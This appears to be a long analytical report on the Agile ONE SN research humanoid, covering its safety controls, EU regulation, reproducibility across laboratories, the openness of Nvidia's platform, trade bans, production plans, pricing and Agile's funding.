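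Testing alone can't fill the gap. Even SIL 2, a level below that of the safety island, requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would require running a policy for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take ten robots 34 years of working day and night. A laboratory may also retrain its policy every week, and the test would have to start again with each new version. Simulation is faster, but it has the errors described in the previous section, and people are harder to simulate than objects such as cups.

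The usual answer is to leave the policy uncertified and put a simpler safety controller between it and the motors. The policy proposes a movement, and the controller reduces or blocks it if it breaks a fixed limit. For a hand approaching a person, the limit could be:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed of the hand, t the system's reaction time, a the braking deceleration and d the distance to the person. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the hand may move at up to 1.3 metres per second when the person is 30 centimetres away, and at up to 0.6 when they are 10 centimetres away. If the policy commands 2 metres per second, the controller lowers the speed, whatever task the robot is doing.

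This argument is convincing for arms, but its weakness is that the controller needs the person's position, and the software that finds people in camera images is usually a neural network too. Nvidia's check for unreliable images addresses this, but it can miss some failures.

Leg movements are harder to block safely, because blocking one may cause the fall the controller should prevent. The controller therefore needs a safe movement to replace it with. On many current humanoids, the program that could supply that movement is itself a learned balance controller. Makers could instead use a simpler, programmed controller that only sits the robot down, which would make it easier to test.

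### EU law in early 2027

The SN should go on sale just as the EU changes its rules for machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Machines placed on the EU market before then have to comply with the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The date counts for each machine separately, so if Agile delivers one SN in early January and an identical one in February, different laws apply to them.

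Both laws exclude machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The European Commission's guide to the old directive limits this exclusion to equipment for particular research projects that goes out of use when they end. The SN is a research machine, but it is a standard robot for many laboratories, and its use is hardly temporary. Agile will therefore probably have to treat it like any other machine, with a risk assessment, instructions and a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules.

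Laboratories may have duties too. Under the new regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's obligations for the change. A software change can be substantial if the maker did not foresee it and it creates a risk that calls for new protective measures. Installing a different balance controller could qualify. Agile could reduce uncertainty for its customers by listing the changes it expects them to make.

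The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced the role of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in regulating machines. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight, will move into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission has to write the new provisions, which must apply from 2 August 2028. An SN sold in early 2027 therefore has to meet the general safety rules for machines, but not yet these AI requirements.

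Even after 2028, they may not cover the SN. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, sets out two conditions. The AI must serve as a safety component, or its failure must endanger people or property. The machine must also belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides an outside assessment. The British government expects few machines to meet both conditions at present.

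A humanoid could need an outside assessment because of its legs. This assessment is always required for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A model that only moves cups does not perform a safety function, but a learned controller is arguably part of one if the emergency stop relies on it to sit the robot down. Agile could reply that the controller no longer changes after training and so is not self-evolving. The wording allows both readings, but a programmed sitting routine would avoid the dispute.

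In *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, industry asked the Commission to postpone the assessment rules for these AI systems by at least 24 months. According to the Department for the Economy, the 2026 regulation keeps the existing assessment routes.

### The missing standard for balancing robots

The law sets general goals, and standards supply the details. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and now includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including force limits like the one for fingers above. It was written for industrial arms, which stay where they are when they lose power. A laboratory can use the standard for the SN's arms, but it doesn't solve the problem that a robot on legs can fall when it loses power.

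ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 Nvidia listed it among the standards it was contributing to, so the text was presumably still in preparation. It isn't clear how well requirements for industrial robots will suit a laboratory where students change the software every week.

Standards for AI in safety functions are also incomplete. Nvidia cites an existing technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which it called "upcoming". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), makers must assess risks by the current state of technology until suitable EU standards exist. Safety around the first SNs will therefore depend largely on Agile's own risk assessment. A laboratory could ask to see the sections on falls and emergency stops before deciding how much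 floor space to clear.

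## One standard robot for many laboratories

Suppose a robot in a Zurich laboratory puts a cup on a tray in 14 of 20 attempts, and a robot in a California laboratory, running the same policy, succeeds in only 9 of 20. If the robots are different models, the gap could come from the cameras, fingers, motors or balance controller. If both are SNs, that rules out most of these causes, leaving the room, the cup, the people and chance. Chance could easily produce a gap this large with 20 attempts each. If the percentages stayed the same over 100 attempts each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

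A shared robot should also let laboratories pool their recordings and reuse each other's code. Nvidia gave similar reasons in June, when it announced its first reference humanoid. Steve Cousins, who directs the Stanford Robotics Center, expected that robot to help with "creating, comparing and sharing robot behaviors on physical hardware". These benefits depend on how many laboratories buy the same robot.

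### The Franka arm and DROID

The best evidence that a standard robot can do this is the Franka Panda, an arm launched in 2017. It has seven joints, each with a torque sensor, and lifts 3 kilograms. It became common in robot-learning laboratories because it was cheap for an arm with such sensors and its maker let researchers send it commands a thousand times a second. The company, then called Franka Emika, filed for insolvency in 2023, and Agile Robots bought it later that year.

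Thirteen institutions in North America, Asia and Europe used the arm to collect the dataset described in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024). They all used the same gripper, camera models and recording software. Over a year, 50 people steered 18 robots through about 76,000 demonstrations in 564 scenes, including kitchens, offices and bathrooms. The demonstrations total 350 hours, or about 19 hours per robot.

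The researchers then tested whether the pooled data helped with new tasks. For each of six tasks, they recorded a small set of demonstrations and trained one policy on those alone, one on those plus DROID, and one on those plus Open X-Embodiment, an older collection from many types of robot. The policies trained with DROID had a success rate roughly 20 percentage points above the next best. The researchers also compared equal numbers of demonstrations from 20 scenes and from many more. Training on the more varied set worked better when they changed the test scene, for instance by adding distracting objects. This is a strong argument for sharing, because one laboratory can record thousands of demonstrations but can't easily find 564 places to record them.

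Besides using identical arms, the institutions had to agree on one controller, one file format and one procedure for moving to a new scene. Even so, the measured camera positions were often inaccurate, as the cameras stood on tripods that people moved. The team published corrected positions for part of the dataset in 2025. The SN's cameras are mounted on the robot itself, which should reduce this problem. The launch reports mention no plan for a shared SN dataset, but if 50 laboratories each contributed 20 hours, it would contain 1,000 hours, almost three times as much as DROID.

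A laboratory that chooses a standard robot depends on the company that makes it, although the software of earlier standard robots has tended to outlast the hardware. In 2010 the American company Willow Garage lent its PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot priced at about $400,000, to 11 institutions. The company closed a few years later and few PR2s still run, but ROS, the open robot software that spread with them, is now used almost everywhere in robotics. Since 2008, teams in one RoboCup football league have all had to use the same small humanoid, the NAO, so their matches compare only software. The NAO's maker went into receivership in 2025.

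### Pooled data and repeated tests since 2025

The first DROID policies needed demonstrations from the place where they would work. Pertsch and colleagues removed this requirement in *FAST* (2025) with a more compact way of encoding movements. They trained a model on DROID and ran it in new scenes at three American universities, without local training. It often succeeded at simple tasks such as picking up an object or wiping a table. This was possible because each university had the same robot setup.

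*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same setup to compare policies. The usual approach to a fair test is to standardise everything, including the table, the objects and the lighting, but this is hard to do at a distance and narrows the test to a few scenes. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and scenes. They ran two policies one after the other from the same starting position, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. A standard way to turn such results into a ranking gives each policy a score s:

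P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If policy A's score is one point higher than B's, A should win about 73% of their comparisons. Evaluators can score a policy relative to all the others without comparing it with each one in every room. They made more than 600 comparisons among seven policies, or about 29 for each possible pair. Their ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test at a single site. This is encouraging for SN buyers because it suggests that laboratories can compare policies reliably without rebuilding each other's rooms, as long as their robots match.

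DROID was still in use in 2026, when Nvidia reported GR00T 1.7's progress on a benchmark based on it. The Unitree G1 has begun to serve as a similar standard among humanoids. SuperMimic could compare its balance controller directly with SONIC because both control the G1.

The case for pooling robot data has weakened in one respect. GR00T 2 learned from more than a thousand times as many hours of video as DROID contains. If it transfers skills well between robot bodies, data from other robots and from people may replace much of what laboratories would otherwise collect together on identical machines. They would still need recordings from the SN, but perhaps only a few hours. The case for repeatability is unaffected, because a claim that a robot succeeds 80% of the time needs checking however its policy learned, and a second copy of the robot makes that much easier.

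### Nvidia's two reference humanoids

The SN is Nvidia's second reference humanoid. The first combines a Unitree H2 Plus body from China with hands from Singapore-based Sharpa. Its figures come from Nvidia's announcement.

| | Agile ONE SN | Unitree H2 Plus design |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 21 October 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Height | 1.4 m | just under 1.83 m |
| Weight | about 43 kg | 68 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 71 (31 in the body, 20 per hand) | 75 (31 in the body, 22 per hand) |
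| Hands | WUJI Hand 2 | Sharpa Wave |
| Payload per arm | 3 kg | 7 kg, briefly 15 kg |
| Computer | Jetson Thor | Jetson Thor |
| Battery life | no figure | about 3 hours |
| Maker of the body | Agile Robots, Munich | Unitree, Hangzhou |
| On sale | early 2027 | late 2026 |
| Price | none in the launch reports | none in the announcement |

The difference of four degrees of freedom is entirely in the hands and matters little compared with the difference in size. By the rough measure used for the SN, the H2 Plus releases about 600 joules in a fall, more than twice as much as the SN, so a laboratory needs more space and probably a gantry. But the H2 Plus can work at full adult height and lift a crate of bottles that would be too heavy for the SN.

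The H2 Plus is also much closer in size and weight to Agile's own factory robot, the Agile ONE, than the SN is. It is less than 10 centimetres taller than the Agile ONE and about a kilogram lighter. On body size alone, a skill developed on the H2 Plus should need less adaptation to run on the Agile ONE than one developed on the SN. Agile's advantage would have to come from motors, software or simulation files that the SN shares with the Agile ONE, and Agile has published no details of these.

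The two designs have different bodies, so Nvidia has standardised the computer and software more than the robot. Code for cameras, training and data storage should move between them fairly easily, because both use the same computer and family of models. Finished policies won't transfer as easily, so a laboratory with an SN can't repeat an H2 Plus result exactly. In June, Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA announces Isaac GR00T humanoid robot reference design* described the first design as an attempt to standardise research, and reproducible benchmarks as the larger test.

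New versions can divide users further. Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 19 days after it announced the SN with GR00T 1.7. Laboratories that publish results will have to state which versions of the model, balance controller and hands they used, or others may try to repeat the experiment on what is in practice a different machine.

### Why add a second within five months?

Neither company has explained why Nvidia wanted another reference humanoid so soon. The reasons given so far, easier handling and skills that can move to the Agile ONE, concern the SN itself. According to Rojas, Nvidia opened the design to academic laboratories in June and expanded to industrial partners in October. The expansion to industry fits Agile's factory business, but it can't be the whole explanation because the SN is also meant for laboratories.

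Politics may be another reason, though this is an inference. In May 2025 every member of a US House committee signed a letter calling Unitree a growing security threat, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025). Reuters' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026) reported in March that two leading senators planned a bill to ban the government from buying Chinese humanoids or using federal funds in connection with them. Such a law could affect universities that buy equipment with federal grants. The United States has also barred Unitree from defence contracts, according to Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*.

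TechNews' *與輝達合造人型機器人，宇樹科技在中國陷入質疑* (2026), from Taiwan, reports that Nvidia's partnership with Unitree also had critics in China, who feared that it would leak Chinese technology and data. Nvidia avoids only some of this trouble by using a body from Munich, since the SN's hands come from Shenzhen and Agile also has a headquarters in Beijing.

A humanoid with a German body still faces an obstacle to sale in the United States. Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*, reported that on 28 July the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment there, announced a ban on humanoid and four-legged robots made abroad. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* explains that new models can't get the approval they need to enter the market, and that the rule does not name China. Models with earlier approval can apparently stay on sale, according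 to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*.

By that wording, the ban covers an SN made in Germany, because the robot has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and Agile announced it almost three months after the ban. Unless the government grants an exemption or Agile builds the robot in the United States, Stanford may not be able to buy one. The H2 Plus is in a better position only if it had approval before the end of July. The ban probably did not prompt the SN, because three months is very little time to specify and build a humanoid, but it makes Europe more important for both makers. An analyst quoted by Humanoid.guide said that many Chinese companies now see Europe as their main destination, so Agile will face more competition there.

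### What else a laboratory could buy

The most obvious alternative is Unitree's smaller humanoid, the G1. In September 2026 Unitree launched an improved version, the G1+, at 95,000 yuan in China (about $13,500), according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). It adds two neck joints, 43% more arm torque and an external power supply, which would let a team record demonstrations without stopping to charge.

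That price is for the standard model. Most laboratories will need the EDU version, which Unitree prices only on request. Only the EDU version of the older G1 let users run their own control programs, and resellers charged several times the standard price for it.

| Robot | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1+ | walking humanoid, about 1.3 m | 95,000 yuan in China, standard model (2026) |
| Rainbow Robotics RB-Y1 | two arms on a wheeled base, 1.4 m | about $80,000 (2024) |
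| iCub | child-sized humanoid, 1.04 m | about €250,000 (older figure) |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 3D-printed humanoid to build oneself, 0.8 m | under $5,000 in parts (2025) |

Only the first of these prices is recent, and none includes local taxes or repairs, but they still show how wide the range is. The SN is better equipped than the G1+ for work with the hands. The standard G1 has no dexterous hands, and its EDU version uses an older, much slower Nvidia computer. A laboratory could add hands, wrist cameras and a Jetson Thor to a G1, but it would then have to integrate them itself, which the SN is meant to make unnecessary.

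The SN's advantage is less clear for walking and balance. The G1 is lighter, and researchers have already published a lot of work on it, including GRAIL and SuperMimic. Unitree supplied more than 5,000 of the about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to figures PBS quotes from the research firm Omdia. A laboratory that wants to compare its results with other people's will find many more for the G1 than for the SN, which nobody owns yet.

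Price probably explains much of this lead. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) quotes the head of an American trade association for uncrewed vehicles, who told lawmakers that research institutions were shifting to "subsidised, artificially low-cost Chinese systems". The association has an interest in restricting such imports, but its description of the trend fits the shipment figures. For the SN to become common in Europe, laboratories will have to decide that its hands and software are worth whatever it costs above a G1.

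### Who has committed to using it

In June Nvidia said four institutions would use the Unitree design: the research institute Ai2, ETH Zurich, the Stanford Robotics Center and a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. Marco Hutter, a professor at ETH Zurich, said the robot would help his teams collect data, test algorithms and check robot behaviours. Nvidia's own researchers also planned to use it.

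For the SN, Agile says only that Stanford and ETH Zurich are interested, a statement 凤凰网科技 attributes to Nvidia. 杨 reports an "intention to use" the robot but gives no source for this stronger wording. No report mentions an order, a number of robots or a delivery date for either university.

Interest from the same two universities is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because both already had plans for the other reference humanoid. They might buy both, for example to test whether a skill transfers from a small robot to a large one. If they chose only the SN, it would take a user from Nvidia's first design rather than bring in a new one. A first order from a university with no other link to Nvidia would be better evidence.

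### How open is the platform?

The main objection to a common platform from Nvidia is that it ties research to one supplier. *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, welcomes the Unitree partnership and compares the H2 Plus with Android because many developers can build on it. But it warns that Nvidia controls the chips and simulation, while the robot maker carries the risk of developing hardware. It argues that Chinese computer and phone makers ended up in the same position, with American companies taking the most profitable parts of the business.

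That concern is about who earns the money, and it applies to Agile almost as much as to Unitree. A laboratory has a different concern: after three years, its programs, simulated rooms and trained students may all depend on Nvidia's tools, and switching would take months even if a competitor's chip were cheaper. Changing to another humanoid would not necessarily help, because 1X, AgiBot, Boston Dynamics and Figure all develop their robots with Nvidia's simulation tools and video models, according to NVIDIA's *NVIDIA and Global Robotics Leaders Take Physical AI to the Real World*. Franka, whose arm made DROID possible, also uses Nvidia's Isaac, according to 杨.

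Nvidia replies that the platform is open and that laboratories can adopt some parts without the others. The parts listed in IT-Online include Isaac Teleop for recording demonstrations and Isaac ROS for moving trained policies onto a robot. Nvidia also says that researchers keep control of their data and logs. It made both promises for the Unitree design, and they presumably hold for the SN. The reply is more convincing for some parts of the platform than for others.

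| Part | What is open | Use without Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | code and trained parameters | possible in principle, with some adaptation |
| Isaac Lab | source code | very limited, since training normally needs an Nvidia graphics processor |
| Isaac Sim | its own source code, but not all of the Omniverse software beneath it | no |
| Newton | source code | yes, but slowly, on an ordinary processor |
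| Isaac OS | source code, according to 凤凰网科技 | not known |
| Robot body and hands | simulation files, but no published construction plans | the simulation files can work in other simulators |

The model is the easiest part to move to non-Nvidia hardware. GR00T runs in PyTorch, which also supports other companies' chips, and it is small enough for many graphics cards. A laboratory would lose the extra speed of TensorRT, which runs only on Nvidia hardware, though that is tolerable for slow tasks. But replacing the computer inside the SN would also mean moving the balance controller and the camera software, and neither company has said whether the robot would work with another computer.

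Simulation creates the strongest tie to Nvidia. Isaac Lab has a permissive licence, so anyone can change it and share the result, but its speed depends on an Nvidia graphics processor. Nvidia describes it as built on Isaac Sim, which relies on Omniverse, Nvidia's software for 3D simulation. A laboratory can reduce its dependence by keeping a copy of its tasks in a simulator such as MuJoCo, which is open source and runs on ordinary processors. The SN's URDF file should make this possible, although friction, motor settings and rewards will need adjusting.

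Even with open parameters, outsiders also can't retrain a model from scratch, because only members of Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition get the full Human 1M dataset. Agile is a member, according to Fierce Sensors, but a university that buys an SN does not automatically become one. The licence terms for a model's parameters can also differ from those for its code, so companies should check the licence of the exact version they use.

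The hardware is the least open part of the SN and of the robot Nvidia announced in June as an "open humanoid robot reference design". Laboratories have to buy the June robot's body from Unitree, and they will have to buy the SN from Agile. Simulation files give the shape and mass of a leg, but not enough information to manufacture one. By contrast, the designers of iCub and Berkeley Humanoid Lite published their construction files, and EconoTimes reported in October that RoboParty had released the hardware files for its RP1 humanoid.

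Published plans can also help others repeat results. ToddlerBot is a small Stanford humanoid whose parts cost under $6,000. A student with no hardware experience built a copy from the instructions, and a policy trained on the original robot worked on the copy. A similar test would suit the SN. Agile could train a policy on one robot, run it unchanged on ten others straight from the production line, and publish all eleven success rates.

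## Production, price and money

The Agile ONE SN has no published price. Chen told Reuters that the company expected to make 1,000 to 2,000 robots in 2027.

The range covers both small humanoids, the S and the SN, and Reuters doesn't give separate figures. If half are SNs, Agile will make 500 to 1,000 of the Nvidia version. The range is a forecast of production rather than sales, so it would include robots that Agile keeps for itself. Agile may well want some, since it already uses arms from its subsidiary Franka to collect training data for AI models in Munich (Ciupek, 2026, *GTC in Berlin*).

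### The other figure, 2,000 in 2026

Stanciuc writes that Agile expects to produce around 2,000 units in 2026 at its new humanoid factory, and that output could double or triple in 2027. That would mean 4,000 to 6,000 robots in 2027, compared with Chen's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 for the same year. The article's summary gives only the 2026 number, which looks like Chen's figure with the wrong year, but the 2027 projection in the body makes a simple slip less likely.

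This is more likely a separate target for everything the factory makes, including the full-size Agile ONE. The two figures would then be compatible, and the small humanoids would make up between a sixth and a half of the 2027 total.

The figure of 2,000 humanoids is still weak. Stanciuc doesn't attribute it to anyone at Agile and wrongly describes the small robot as already on sale. The only support comes from a factory visit in September. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, reports that Agile aimed to ship "thousands of units this year" but doesn't specify which units, and Agile also makes arms and mobile robots. According to Stanciuc, Audi and other manufacturers were still testing Agile's latest systems in November, so it is hard to see who would have taken 2,000 humanoids by then.

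### The factory in Fürstenfeldbruck

Agile opened its humanoid factory in early 2026 in Fürstenfeldbruck, a town west of Munich. It designed the plant to build up to 10,000 humanoids a year, according to *Milliardenbewertung*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Chen's plan for the small robots would use 10 to 20% of that capacity. With 250 working days a year, that is four to eight robots a day, compared with 40 at full capacity.

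No one has reported how many humanoids have left the plant. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots Raises $500 Million at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes that Agile gave no production or shipment totals when it announced its new funding. The dpa report describes the full-size Agile ONE as now in series production, but that term only means that a company builds the same design repeatedly, whether it makes ten robots a month or 500.

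It is also uncertain whether the small robots will be made in Fürstenfeldbruck. The plant can make humanoids with legs as well as wheels, and it appears to have room. But Agile's November 2025 promise to manufacture in Germany was about the full-size model. The company also produces in China and India, one of its vice presidents told Lüber (2026) in *The hand must become intelligent*. A Chinese factory would be closer to the supplier of the SN's hands. A buyer who cares where the robot is made would need to ask for the place of final assembly, because "Munich-based" only describes where the company is.

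Floor space is unlikely to limit production in 2027, but the difficulty of starting up a new product could. If monthly output rose by the same amount each month from zero, Agile would have to build about 150 small humanoids in December 2027 to reach 1,000 for the year, and about 310 to reach 2,000. Building 310 a month is equivalent to about 3,700 a year, still well below the plant's capacity.

The SN's 71 joints make quality harder to control. If each joint had a 99.9% chance of passing its final test, the chance that all 71 passed would be 0.999⁷¹, or about 93%. Agile would then have to repair roughly 140 of every 2,000 robots before delivery.

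Much of the work is still manual. Koetsier saw robots assembling other robots in the German factory, while people put together the hands and did the final assembly. The SN's hands come from Wuji, so at least part of the most difficult work takes place elsewhere.

Agile has more manufacturing experience than most humanoid start-ups. It reports 20,000 industrial systems in use, mainly non-humanoid robots. In *Founder Spotlight*, an interview published by HSG, one of Agile's investors, Chen recalls that engineers from Germany lived for a time on the campus of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn to learn where their robots fell short of the human workers.

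### How the plan compares with the market

Two thousand robots would have been a large share of the humanoid market in 2025. Omdia's estimates of worldwide shipments that year range from about 13,000 to 15,000, so Agile's plan equals 7 to 15% of the total. Unitree alone shipped more than 5,000.

The market has grown quickly since. Shanghai-based AgiBot completed its 15,000th robot on 28 June 2026, less than three months after its 10,000th, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). At that rate, AgiBot would take at most about five weeks to build as many robots as Agile hopes to build in a year.

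These totals are not quite comparable. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes all 15,000 as humanoids, while Gasgoo uses the broader term "embodied" robots. The 15,000th was a Genie G2, which has two arms but moves on wheels. Counting only robots with legs would give a lower total for AgiBot.

Past targets in the industry are a mixed guide to whether Agile will reach its own.

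| Company | Target or stated capacity | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | a few hundred at most, by outside estimates |
| Figure AI | a plant for up to 12,000 a year, announced in 2025 | about 150 shipped in 2025, by Omdia's estimate |
| Agility Robotics | a plant for up to 10,000 a year, announced in 2023 | revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 |
| AgiBot | up to 5,000 robots in 2025 | about 4,000 built that year |

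Agility is the closest comparison for the Fürstenfeldbruck plant, since both companies announced the same capacity. Its revenue of $1.8 million became public in September 2026 in a filing for its planned merger with a listed shell company, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Agility Robotics annonce 1,8 million de dollars de revenus* (2026). At $100,000 per robot, that would amount to 18 sales. More robots could be at work because Agility also rents them out, but a factory's stated capacity has still been a poor predictor of its output.

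AgiBot came much closer to its target than the American companies did. It has nearby suppliers for most parts, and it sells many robots for research, data collection and shows, which don't require a robot to work a full factory shift. Agile's small humanoids have a similar market and some of the same suppliers, so 1,000 robots is plausible for 2027 if production starts on time. Reaching 2,000 in the first year would be an unusually good result.

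### Could laboratories absorb 2,000?

Unitree's sales are the best evidence that researchers will buy humanoids by the thousands. Research and education brought in nearly three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its listing prospectus. If they accounted for a similar share of the robots sold, laboratories and schools bought more than 3,500 Unitree humanoids in 2025. But many of those buyers are in China, where Agile would have to compete with Unitree's low prices, and Agile may be unable to sell the SN in the United States.

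The small NAO humanoid is a less encouraging comparison. Its makers sold more than 10,000 over more than a decade, many of them to schools. That is fewer than 1,000 a year, though the robot cost around $10,000 and had no serious competitor for much of that time.

If university laboratories bought an average of two SNs each, Agile would need 1,000 laboratories as customers to sell 2,000 robots. Companies could help it reach that total because they buy more robots at once. AgiBot, for example, used about 100 robots to record its open dataset, AgiBot World. Ten companies with similar plans could buy 1,000 SNs, although a firm that wants data for factory work may prefer a robot that can lift more than 3 kilograms per arm.

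The headline of another article on the site that published Koetsier (2026), *Germany’s Agile Robots Raises $500 Million From Softbank, Nvidia*, refers to a plan by the logistics company GXO for up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids. GXO alone might therefore use as many robots as the lower end of Agile's forecast. Agile has announced no orders for the SN.

### What the robot might cost

The SN may never have a public list price. According to the research firm Sacra, Agile sells its arms and systems only by quotation, and the price depends on how much integration work the customer needs. This suits factories better than laboratories, which often have to state a price in a grant application a year before they buy.

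The price of Franka arms gives some idea of what Agile's research customers are used to paying. Sacra puts the historical price of the Panda generation at $30,000 to $40,000. The SN has two arms, two legs, two dexterous hands and a powerful computer, so it would be surprising if it cost less than one Panda, unless Agile or Nvidia subsidised it. Unitree's cheapest humanoids sell for low prices, but they don't have hands like the SN's.

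The table shows what the plan would bring in at three assumed prices. The last column compares each amount with the $690 million in revenue that Sacra says Agile has forecast for 2026.

| Assumed price | 1,000 robots | 2,000 robots | 2,000 robots as a share of $690 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $25 million | $50 million | 7% |
| $50,000 | $50 million | $100 million | 14% |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $200 million | 29% |

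At $50,000, the robot would fit into many research budgets. For example, a European Research Council grant for an early-career scientist is worth up to €1.5 million over five years, and one SN would use about 3% of that. Repairs, spare hands and computers for training would cost extra.

Koetsier reports that Agile also envisions leasing robots to factories for busy seasons. A lease might suit a six-month student project, though Agile hasn't offered one for the SN.

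### Suppliers and early investors in China

Agile makes many of its own motors, gears and sensors, which should reduce its dependence on other firms. The clearest exception is the SN's hands, which Wuji supplies from Shenzhen. If all 2,000 robots were SNs, Wuji would have to deliver 4,000 hands within a year, and a delay would hold up otherwise finished robots. Agile could fit its own hands instead, but the robot would no longer match the configuration agreed with Nvidia, and a policy trained on Wuji hands would need retraining.

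A robot with 71 joints needs many small motors, which adds to its dependence on China wherever it is assembled. China produces most of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 its government began to require export licences for several of the materials in them. Elon Musk said soon afterwards that the rule had affected production of Tesla's Optimus.

Agile has had links with China since its first years. According to Sacra, its early investors included Hillhouse, the Abu Dhabi Royal Group and Sequoia Capital China, which has since become independent under the name HSG. Chen told HSG that suppliers hardly believed a small, unknown German company that talked about large volumes until they saw who its investors were. HSG has an interest in publishing this story, but it is plausible, because a parts maker that prepares to supply thousands of motors takes a risk if the customer runs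 out of money.

Chen describes the company's approach as combining German precision engineering with the speed and scale of Chinese robotics. Besides its second headquarters in Beijing, Agile has production and development sites in seven Chinese cities, but Sacra estimates that Chinese investors now hold less than 10% of the company. Its largest investor is Japanese.

The distinction could matter to governments. Sacra expects Agile to remain under political scrutiny as the EU and the United States examine foreign investment in technology more strictly. Chinese regulators blocked SoftBank's planned $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics business, according to Stanciuc, although the buyer was Japanese and the seller Swiss. A future sale of Agile might therefore need Chinese as well as German approval.

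### Trade rules and the American expansion

Agile wants to use part of its new money to grow in the United States, where it recently opened an office in Silicon Valley. The American ban on new foreign-made humanoids, announced in July 2026, is an obstacle to doing that with the SN. Agile's robot arms are not humanoids or four-legged robots, so the company can presumably expand with those first. How the ban affects the full-size Agile ONE depends on whether that robot obtained radio approval beforehand.

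Building the SN in the United States might solve the problem, but perhaps not with its current parts. When the same authority banned new foreign-made drones in December 2025, it also banned critical components made abroad. If it treats humanoids the same way, an SN assembled in California with hands from Shenzhen could still be banned, and Agile would have to find American-made hands or obtain an exemption.

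None of the reports on the funding mentions a planned humanoid factory in the United States. EconoTimes notes that Agile did not divide the money among projects or locations, and that the expansion may include more capacity in Germany. It seems safest to assume that most SN buyers in 2027 will be outside the United States.

Europe subjects the SN to safety rules but does not ban foreign robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machines from any country, so it permits Wuji's hands on a German robot. But it does not protect Agile from a cheaper Chinese robot that meets the same requirements.

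### From $220 million to $8.5 billion

In September 2021, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led Agile's best-known earlier funding round, which raised $220 million and valued the company at about $1 billion, according to Sacra. In April 2022, Foxconn led a further $30 million investment at about the same valuation.

By June 2026 SoftBank was in early talks about a funding round that reports put at around $800 million. Sacra expected SoftBank to contribute more than $300 million of that. On 12 November Agile announced a smaller round of $500 million. SoftBank led it, with Nvidia, the Japanese industrial group Hitachi and T.Capital, the investment arm of Deutsche Telekom. The reason for the reduction isn't public.

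Gasgoo's *Seeds| Agile Robots completes $500 million funding, valuation reaches $8.5 billion* (2026) describes the $8.5 billion valuation as "post-money", meaning that it includes the new $500 million. The investors therefore valued the company at $8 billion before the investment. If all the money went into new shares, they received about 5.9% of the company (500/8,500).

Publicly disclosed funding accounts for less than half of the company's $2 billion total in invested capital. Sacra found between $270 million and $380 million of disclosed equity before this round. Adding this round's $500 million gives at most $880 million, which leaves at least $1.1 billion unaccounted for. The 2021 investment was a Series C and the new one is a Series F, so part of the gap is probably a Series D and a Series E whose amounts Agile did not publish. "Invested capital" might also include loans.

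Agile spent about €83 million on research and development in 2024, according to Sacra. The new funding, worth €450 million at dpa's exchange rate, would cover more than five years of spending at that level. The company has grown since then, so the money will last for less time than that.

### What investors are paying for

The latest audited revenue figure is for 2024. Sacra puts it at €199 million, or about $215 million, so the valuation is about 40 times revenue. The multiple is lower using Sacra's revenue estimate for 2025, and lower still using the company's forecast for 2026.

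| Business | Valuation or agreed price | Annual revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile, audited 2024 | $8.5 billion | $215 million | 40 |
| Agile, estimated 2025 | $8.5 billion | $339 million | 25 |
| Agile, forecast 2026 | $8.5 billion | $690 million | 12 |
| Agility Robotics, 2025 | $2.5 billion | $1.8 million | about 1,400 |
| ABB's robotics business, 2024 | $5.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 2.3 |

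Agile looks cheap compared with Agility, but even on the 2026 forecast it looks very expensive compared with the price SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB's long-established robotics business, so investors are evidently paying for what they expect Agile to become.

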